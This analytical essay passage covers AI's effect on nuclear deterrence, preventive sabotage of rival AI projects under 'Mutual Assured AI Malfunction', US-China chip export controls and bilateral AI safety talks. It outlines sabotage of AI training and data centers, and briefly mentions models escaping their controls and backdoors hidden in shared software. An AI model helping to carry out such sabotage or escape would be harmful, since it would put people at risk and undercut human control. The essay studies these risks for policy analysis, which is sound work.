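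Missile defense would be more dangerous combined with a first strike. If B launches 300 missiles and A's defenses stop 80 percent, 60 get through. If A has already destroyed 95 percent of the missiles on the ground, B can launch only 15 and 3 get through. Even then, B might have other ways to retaliate. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a state could also try to smuggle a bomb into enemy territory before a war. Since large defenses take years to build, rivals would have time to prepare.

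### Command systems

Instead of destroying the missiles, an attacker might try to prevent anyone from ordering their launch. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that autonomous weapons could knock out command facilities especially quickly. AI could also help track the trucks and aircraft that serve as mobile command posts. A cyberattack seems the most plausible route, since many military systems are slow to receive software fixes.

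The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, many with backups that use different software and frequencies. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. An attacker can't test malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake an intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, though a delay could help an attacker that was striking launchers and submarines at the same time.

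States have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its command collapsed. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains why a state might automate retaliation like this, and adds that AI could improve early warning, making a state less likely to miss an attack. But a machine that can retaliate without orders can also do so by mistake. This danger was one reason Presidents Biden and Xi stated in 2024 that humans should control nuclear launches (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

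### When a partial advantage matters

Few of these experts expect AI to soon let a state destroy a rival's entire arsenal, but they disagree about the value of destroying most of it. Many academics think a 90 percent success rate is nearly worthless, because the remaining weapons would still devastate the attacker. American governments have long favored *damage limitation*, the view that reducing the harm is worthwhile even if some weapons get through. In Winter-Levy's example, losing 2 cities is vastly different from losing 20.

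Suppose A can destroy nine-tenths of B's weapons, reducing the damage from retaliation from 500 to 50. An unprovoked nuclear strike still makes no sense, since A would suffer damage worth ten times the prize. But the effect on a conventional invasion is very different. If the fighting costs 1 and there is a 1 percent chance of nuclear escalation, A's expected cost falls from 6 to 1.5. That is below the threshold of 2, so A invades. (This is generous to A, because B would probably aim its surviving weapons at the largest cities.)

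B could restore deterrence by raising the chance of escalation, in this example to just above 2 percent. It might keep its forces on higher alert or allow lower-ranking officers to launch, but either measure would increase the risk of accidental war.

A partial advantage also matters if A fears that B is about to strike. Attacking first limits the damage to 50, while waiting risks 500. Leaving aside the prize and the cost of the attack, A does better to strike first if it thinks the chance that B is about to attack is above one in ten. B faces a similar choice if it expects to lose most of its weapons by waiting. A technology that neither side would use in calm times could therefore be very dangerous in a crisis.

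B can have good reason to refuse an unequal deal long before A is confident enough to attack. If B would lose 500 in a nuclear attack, it should refuse a deal that brings it 1 but raises the chance of such an attack by more than one in 500. This may partly explain why CoCom's technology controls continued after the arrival of nuclear deterrence. Morrow's reply still applies, though, so B should sign the deal and buy decoys if spending 0.3 of its gain on them would cancel the added danger.

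### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

Countermeasures work only if states have time to adopt them. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class will serve until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses this example to argue that if AI sped up science considerably, a rival might find ways to defeat nuclear forces like these faster than their owner could modify them.

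Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe in *Superintelligence Strategy* how a lead might grow that quickly. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system, each doing research at 100 times human speed, working together to design the next generation of AI. Even if this made AI development only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. A country that reached this point six months before its rival could use those months to make what would have been five years of progress at the old pace. The result might be *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which could then design new weapons.

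Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military superiority. With "subnuclear dominance," a state could defeat its rivals' conventional forces but would still face nuclear retaliation. In the example, A would gain only 5 even from certain victory, so a 1 percent chance of losing 500 to retaliation would still deter it. With a "strategic monopoly," the state could also neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons, for instance by locating every submarine and mobile launcher, and nothing would then prevent it from using its conventional advantage.

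According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the winner of this race will not rule the world if very advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. But if AI undermines deterrence, other countries will take serious risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, which endangers the winner too.

Fearon doubts that even *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people, would produce a strategic monopoly. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to the editors' summary, he argues that AGI would not provide a perfect defense or a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the task is too complex, nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender has too many ways to respond. Pimpale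 (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident that deterrence would survive a large lead in AI. In a related essay, Pimpale argues that research with AI could make it practical to design and field the weapons for a disarming strike.

The objections from physics are strong against sensors and weapons that engineers already understand, but weaker against inventions that nobody has thought of yet. The problem of testing seems harder to overcome, because a president who relied on an AI system to locate every Chinese warhead would be risking many cities on a result that nobody could check in advance. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Armed forces also take time to absorb new technology, even when it arrives suddenly.

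Winter-Levy observes that the leader's rivals would see millions of new ocean sensors or a huge missile defense system, but might never learn that AI had improved the leader's analysis of intelligence it was already collecting. B could therefore lose part of its second-strike capability without knowing that it needed to respond, or exhaust its resources preparing for an advance that had not happened.

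### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

A state that expects to fall behind may consider attacking while it still can. Suppose B thinks A's AI project has a 30 percent chance of leading to a strategic monopoly, and that sabotage would halve that chance but reduce B's payoff by 0.25. The sabotage might also start a nuclear war, which would reduce B's payoff by 500.

If B expects to lose only its half of the region, worth 5, under a monopoly, sabotage prevents an average loss of 0.75. B should then hold back if the risk of nuclear war is above one in 1,000. If B expects a monopoly to be as bad as nuclear war, sabotage prevents an average loss of 75, and B would accept a risk of almost 15 percent. The technology and the chance of success are the same in both cases, and only B's belief about what it would lose differs.

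Burdette and Demelash, researchers at RAND, reach a similar conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, they judge preventive attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. They point out that a state might go to war either to secure these advantages or to deny them to a rival. Governments have considered preventive attacks before, as when the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

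Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger could become a source of stability. They propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, in which each state knows that its rivals will disable any project that seems likely to give it a monopoly. A rival would start by spying, then secretly sabotage the AI's training. If that failed, it could openly attack data centers or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles. Burying a data center would make construction take three to five times as long and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Since no state could protect its project, none would have much reason to race for a monopoly. They recommend agreeing in advance on what each step would mean, placing data centers far from cities and allowing inspections.

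AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress toward superintelligence, and that this is harder than the proposal assumes. B's threat achieves nothing if B misses the decisive project, and B may start a conflict over a consumer product if it mistakes an ordinary data center for a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could check a site without revealing its secrets, but call the idea speculative.

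Covert sabotage is also a weak deterrent because training runs often fail on their own, so A may not notice the sabotage, or may blame B for an ordinary failure. Sabotage that A never detects can delay its project but cannot deter A from continuing. A could not mistake a missile strike for an accident, but striking a nuclear power's territory could provoke the retaliation that B wants to avoid. MAIM is therefore most believable as a threat of covert sabotage, even though that threat is the least effective deterrent.

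*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favor of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops them first. If such preparations cut B's loss under a rival's monopoly from 500 to 50, the highest risk of nuclear war that B would accept to sabotage the rival's project would fall from about 15 percent to 1.5 percent.

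B can also refuse deals that would help A's project, which is much safer than sabotage. Suppose B gives up a gain of 1 by refusing and lowers A's chance of a monopoly by one percentage point. If B would lose 5 under a monopoly, refusing reduces its expected loss by only 0.05, so it isn't worthwhile. If B believes it would lose 500, the reduction is 5, which is more than the gain it gives up. A government with a perfectly secure second strike today could therefore still worry a great deal about relative gains in AI, if it believes that a rival's lead might one day end that security.

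## American and Chinese AI policy since 2022 as a test

Powell argues that states' concern about relative gains depends on the cost of war. American and Chinese policies since 2022 offer a test of this argument because the two countries lead the world in AI, trade heavily with each other and could one day fight over Taiwan. If governments reason as Powell argues, they should restrict trade in goods with high conversion, such as advanced chips, but not in goods with low conversion, such as furniture. They should restrict sales to possible enemies but not to allies. They should also tighten controls when force starts to look more usable and relax them when it looks less usable.

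Which goods and countries the controls target does little to distinguish Powell's argument from Grieco's, because Grieco also expected states to worry most about adversaries and about gains that readily turn into power. Changes in the controls over time are a better test, because if war becomes more costly while the goods and the rivals stay the same, Powell's argument predicts looser controls and Grieco's formula does not.

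A chip sale differs from the earlier deals because the seller gets money and the buyer gets computing power, and the two may add to military strength at different rates. Suppose a sale brings the United States 3 in profit and China 2 in computing power. If each unit of computing power adds 0.1 to a side's chance of winning a war and each unit of profit adds only 0.01, China's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.67. With 10 at stake, China would gain from attacking if war cost it less than 1.7, even though the United States gained more from the sale.

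### What the United States has restricted

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for export controls in September 2022. In a speech published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He argued that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" because so many other technologies depend on advanced logic and memory chips.

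This is an argument about conversion, but it goes further than Powell's model requires. A state that only wants to be safe from attack gains nothing from a larger lead once its rival would lose by attacking. It might still want a larger lead if it is unsure what war would cost the rival, if it expects to use the lead in disputes short of war, or if it hopes for the decisive superiority discussed in the last section. Sullivan did not say which of these reasons he had in mind.

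Sullivan spoke seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The invasion may have made American officials take the danger of an attack on Taiwan more seriously, which would fit the prediction about timing. But Sullivan concluded from it that controls work. He said that restrictions on Russia had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and that such measures could weaken an adversary's forces over time.

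Three weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the main American controls on chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covers advanced chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. It also requires licenses for items going to supercomputers and chip factories in China, and it applies to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

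The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule on the grounds that China could use these chips to modernize its military, including weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses. It also cited China's strategy of "military-civil fusion," which aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces. In the model's terms, China is trying to increase conversion, which gives a rival more reason to worry about its civilian progress. The human rights concern is unrelated to relative gains.

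Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with new chips that fell just below the limits. The government tightened the limits in October 2023 and extended them in December 2024 to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run quickly. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up licensing tiers for the whole world. After protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

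Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries' data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this. It requires exporters to get a license to ship advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

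Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance," which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. That is far fewer than leading laboratories use to train their largest models, but more than most businesses would rent.

The best evidence that the United States is concerned about conversion is that it lets Chinese online retailers and social media companies rent the same chips, in any quantity, to recommend products and videos to their users. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that this use does not pose the same threat to national security. If the government simply disliked Chinese gains, it would have had no reason to allow this very profitable use of AI. The exemption may be hard to police, because a company could later use the same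 chips to train a model.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. None of these countries is a military rival of the United States, and Thailand is a treaty ally. The stated reason is that companies there might pass the chips on to China, so the restriction is still aimed at a rival. But companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters report the sales, so a Japanese company building a data center in Malaysia would need a license but an American competitor would not.

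Policy on ordinary trade has moved in the opposite direction. The two governments have set up a Board of Trade to consider tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction. The American cuts would mostly cover consumer goods, and the Chinese cuts would include some farm products. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the board appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods," which excludes advanced chips, AI and military technology. Powell's argument predicts this division. It also resembles the late Cold War, when the United States sold grain to the Soviet Union but kept CoCom's controls on technology.

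### Reversals over Nvidia's chips

The timing of American policy fits the theory much less well. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. In July it agreed to let the sales resume. In December it agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

Nothing obvious made a war with China so much more costly between April and July, but the trade dispute changed a great deal. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 sales were part of the deal to get the magnets back.

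The 25 percent payment is also hard to explain as a security measure. It moves money from an American company to the American government, so it barely changes how much either country gains from the sale. If the chips would help China win a war, they would do so whether or not the US Treasury gets a share.

A better defense of the reversals is that withholding chips reduces China's computing power now but also gives Chinese chipmakers more customers and more reason to catch up. Suppose selling chips would add 2 units to China's computing power over the next few years, while refusing would speed up its own industry enough to add 3 units later. A government that cared only about the military balance might then prefer to sell. If it expected a war soon, it should refuse, because the 3 units would arrive after the fighting. Officials who agree about the cost of war can therefore disagree about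 chip sales, and policy may change when one group wins the argument.

In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a license, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The remote-access rule appeared that month, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and took effect on the day of their meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi described relations as generally stable and positive. It would have been odd to tighten the controls then if the danger of war determined their timing.

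An alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia better explains the rule's timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The rule was already long awaited, so the scandal probably sped it up but did not inspire it.

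### China's controls and its reluctance to buy

China has restricted exports too. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. In December 2024, a day after the United States added controls on memory chips, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earths. Under these rules, officials would generally refuse sales to foreign armed forces and review case by case any sale for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses.

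China said these measures protected its national security and fulfilled its duty to prevent the spread of weapons. The rare-earth rules single out military users, which fits a concern about conversion. But China announced them soon after the United States extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A few weeks later, when the two governments reached a truce, China suspended the rules for a year. Neither the metals nor the cost of war had changed in those weeks, so China was probably using the controls mainly as leverage.

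In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back China's high-tech industries. China's Commerce Ministry said that the remote-access rule broke with an understanding between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). These statements are weak evidence about American motives, since China would have reason to make them whatever the motives were. They do show how the controls look from Beijing, where a measure that protects American security is easily taken for an attack on Chinese growth.

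China also objects to being left out of groups that include American allies. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November 2026, China's Foreign Ministry said that nobody should divide the field along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups, Sina News reported.

More surprisingly, China has bought few of the chips it is allowed to buy. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right, China is turning down a trade that would immediately give it better computing power.

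Fear of dependence probably explains this better than fear of American military strength, since the chips would help China more than the profits would help the American armed forces. Suppose that buying American chips would bring China a gain of 2, but that the United States might cut off the supply once Chinese companies relied on it, causing China a loss of 5. If China thinks there is an even chance of this, the expected loss is 2.5, which is more than the gain, so China should decline. Grieco had warned about this kind of pressure from a partner, and the American reversals of 2025 have given China good reason to expect it. China may also want to protect its chipmakers from a stronger competitor, as the Europeans may have wanted to protect their industries after the Tokyo Round.

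### Other explanations for the controls

Several motives could produce restrictions on chips. The table sets out what should change American policy under each.

| Explanation | Controls should tighten when | Controls should loosen when |
|---|---|---|
| Powell's argument | war looks cheaper for China, or chips become more useful in war | war looks more costly, or chips matter less |
| Commercial advantage | foreign companies threaten American ones | lost sales outweigh the benefits |
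| Bargaining leverage | the United States wants a concession | China makes one |
| Domestic politics | a scandal or Congress creates pressure | industry lobbies successfully |
| Fear of falling behind in AI | China catches up | the American lead looks safe |

Commercial advantage is a poor explanation for the original controls, because they cost American chipmakers one of their largest markets, but it may explain some details. The export control office says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the United States also wants other countries to adopt American technology. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The exemption for American companies in Malaysia and elsewhere serves that aim, although American companies may also be easier to supervise. Washington could show that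 supervision was the real reason by offering the same exemption to Japanese or European companies that accepted the same reporting.

Bargaining leverage explains the reversal of July 2025 and most of China's suspensions. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concludes that Beijing was trying to prevent new tariffs and export controls and to gain time, which gives the United States something to trade. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If Trump gives up the remote-access rule there in exchange for tariff cuts or rare earths, the rule will look more like a bargaining chip than a defense against attack.

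Domestic politics helps explain when controls appear, but not why they have become stricter under presidents of both parties. Morrison Foerster describes the trend since October 2022 as a steady expansion "in fits and starts." The pressure from Congress also needs explaining, since legislators could hardly have made chip sales an issue if nobody had thought the chips were dangerous in Chinese hands.

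Fear of falling behind is the hardest motive to separate from the one Powell describes. In a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan wrote that American policy had long assumed that China was running the same race a few steps behind and that the American lead would last. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Both men could be worried about what China would do with a lead, or they could simply want their country to come first.

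An ally that reached the frontier of AI would help tell these motives apart. If Americans were worried only about attack, they should not mind a Japanese or British company building the world's best model. The dispute over the FSX fighter suggests they might mind a good deal, though mostly for commercial reasons.

### What officials have said about war

Powell's argument depends on the cost of war, but the official reasons for the controls hardly involve it. Sullivan's speech contains no estimate of how likely or costly a war with China would be. The 2022 rule refers to military modernization, and in 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the dangers as more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. These all concern what China could do with computing power, not whether it would find starting a war worthwhile.

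Officials do talk about war in other settings. China's account of Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing included a warning that mishandling Taiwan would lead to "clashes and even conflicts," according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough*. Six months later, Xi again pressed Trump on Taiwan and raised AI safety in the same meeting, but China's account of that meeting does not connect the two.

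This silence is only weak evidence against Powell. A government that published its estimate of the cost of war would be telling its rival how much it might concede to avoid one. Officials may also take the danger for granted, since there would be little point in denying China better weapons if nobody thought it might use them. Some of the listed dangers don't require a war. China could use a better model for espionage every day, at little risk of retaliation, so the relevant cost would be that of a cyberattack, which has always been low. On that reading, Powell's argument still holds, but the cost of conventional war has little to do with the controls.

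Internal records would be better evidence. They would strongly support Powell if they showed that officials deciding on the H200 had studied how the chips would affect a war over Taiwan, and had changed their advice when the expected cost of such a war changed. Historians may have to wait decades for those records. Until then, the most useful test would be an event that made war less attractive without making chips less useful, such as Taiwan acquiring enough drones to make an invasion look hopeless. If Powell is right, the United States would then relax its controls, at least on chips whose main danger lies in a conventional war. If the United States instead wants leverage or a permanent lead in AI, the drones should not affect its controls.

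### Official talks on AI

While restricting trade in chips, the two governments have begun to cooperate on the dangers of AI. They held talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Neither side had to give up much for this agreement. Each would presumably want humans to control its own weapons anyway, and each is safer if the other does the same. The agreement also transfers no technology, so in the model's terms it creates almost no gap in gains. If one side secretly handed the decision to a machine, the other would have great difficulty finding out, but that problem is cheating, which worried Axelrod and Keohane more than unequal gains did.

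Talks resumed under Trump. He and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments held the first session in September as part of their economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

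The arrangement is still vague. Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents with its models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Conversion could become a problem here too, because a government reporting that a model had escaped its controls or broken into a network might have to reveal what the model could do. It would be most reluctant to do so with its most advanced systems.

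After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without them. He insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition." In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for the two countries to coordinate on safety, with no mention of military decisions. As Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

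It could be harder to keep than the nuclear agreement. A nuclear launch is a single decision that a president can make in minutes, and a country with secure forces would gain little by handing it to a machine. In a conventional war, an army that let AI choose thousands of targets without review could act faster than one that waited for people, so each side would be tempted to break the rule. An inspector who saw a person at a screen would not know whether that person was deciding anything.

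Wider rules look unlikely for now. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China says it wants the United Nations to play the central role. Each position suits the country that holds it, because binding limits would hold back the United States, as the leader in AI, more than China, and China would have more support in the United Nations than in a group of American allies.

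### Which safety research could rivals share?

American and Chinese researchers have cooperated more freely than their governments. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that they work together more than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, American papers on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country. Most of this work is public, so anyone can use the results and neither country gains much of a lead from them.

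Joint projects between governments would be more sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks:

- The research could make AI in general more capable, including in dangerous ways.
- It could improve a rival's abilities more than one's own.
- It could expose secrets about other technologies, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It could give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

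Only the second is a relative-gains problem in the strict sense. They then judged how far each risk applies to four areas of research.

| Area | Could it help a rival more? | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) | Little, if the parties only confirm what they have already told each other | Inspectors might learn about a site's security, or a rival might build in a way to fake compliance |
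| Protocols (shared standards and good practice) | Very little, since they set down common knowledge | States may steer standards to suit their own industries |
| Infrastructure (shared software and computing) | Possibly, though shared use makes a rival's progress easier to notice | A partner could misuse the computing power or tamper with the software |
| Evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do) | Yes, if the parties share ways of getting the most out of a model | Tests of cyber abilities may reveal secrets |

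Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas, which mostly matches what a concern about conversion would predict. Evaluations are the clearest case, because testers try to find the most a model can do, and the same techniques can make it more useful. For instance, asking a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. A good test of dangerous abilities could also give a rival a target to aim for. Tests for false or biased statements carry much less of this risk.

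Infrastructure fits this pattern less well. Bucknall and colleagues think a rival would be unlikely to gain a large lead from shared computing unnoticed, but they still consider infrastructure a harder area for cooperation than verification, largely because a partner could misuse or sabotage it. Low conversion therefore seems helpful but not sufficient for cooperation. These are also expert judgments about projects that mostly do not exist yet, so they show what governments might reasonably accept, not what they have accepted.

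In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its *permissive action links*, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. During the same years, the United States was restricting the sale of far less dangerous goods to the Soviet Union.

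Some areas may be easy to share because they are worth little to anyone. A protocol that only records what both sides already know creates no gap, but it may not benefit either of them much. Verification could be worth far more, because it would help the two governments make agreements they cannot make now. In the earlier example of greater uncertainty, B had to refuse a profitable deal because A knew how much its own AI would help in a war and B did not. If B could check how much computing power A was using to train its models, it might be able to sign.

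The more a method of verification reveals, however, the more it may help a rival. Engineers from both countries might need detailed knowledge of how AI chips work to build checks into them, and the United States has spent four years trying to keep that knowledge from China. Some proposals would avoid part of this problem by using separate devices that work with any chip. The Open Skies Treaty handled a similar problem by setting an agreed limit on the resolution of the sensors its members could fly over each other's territory. The sensors could spot an army preparing to attack but couldn't show much about its equipment.
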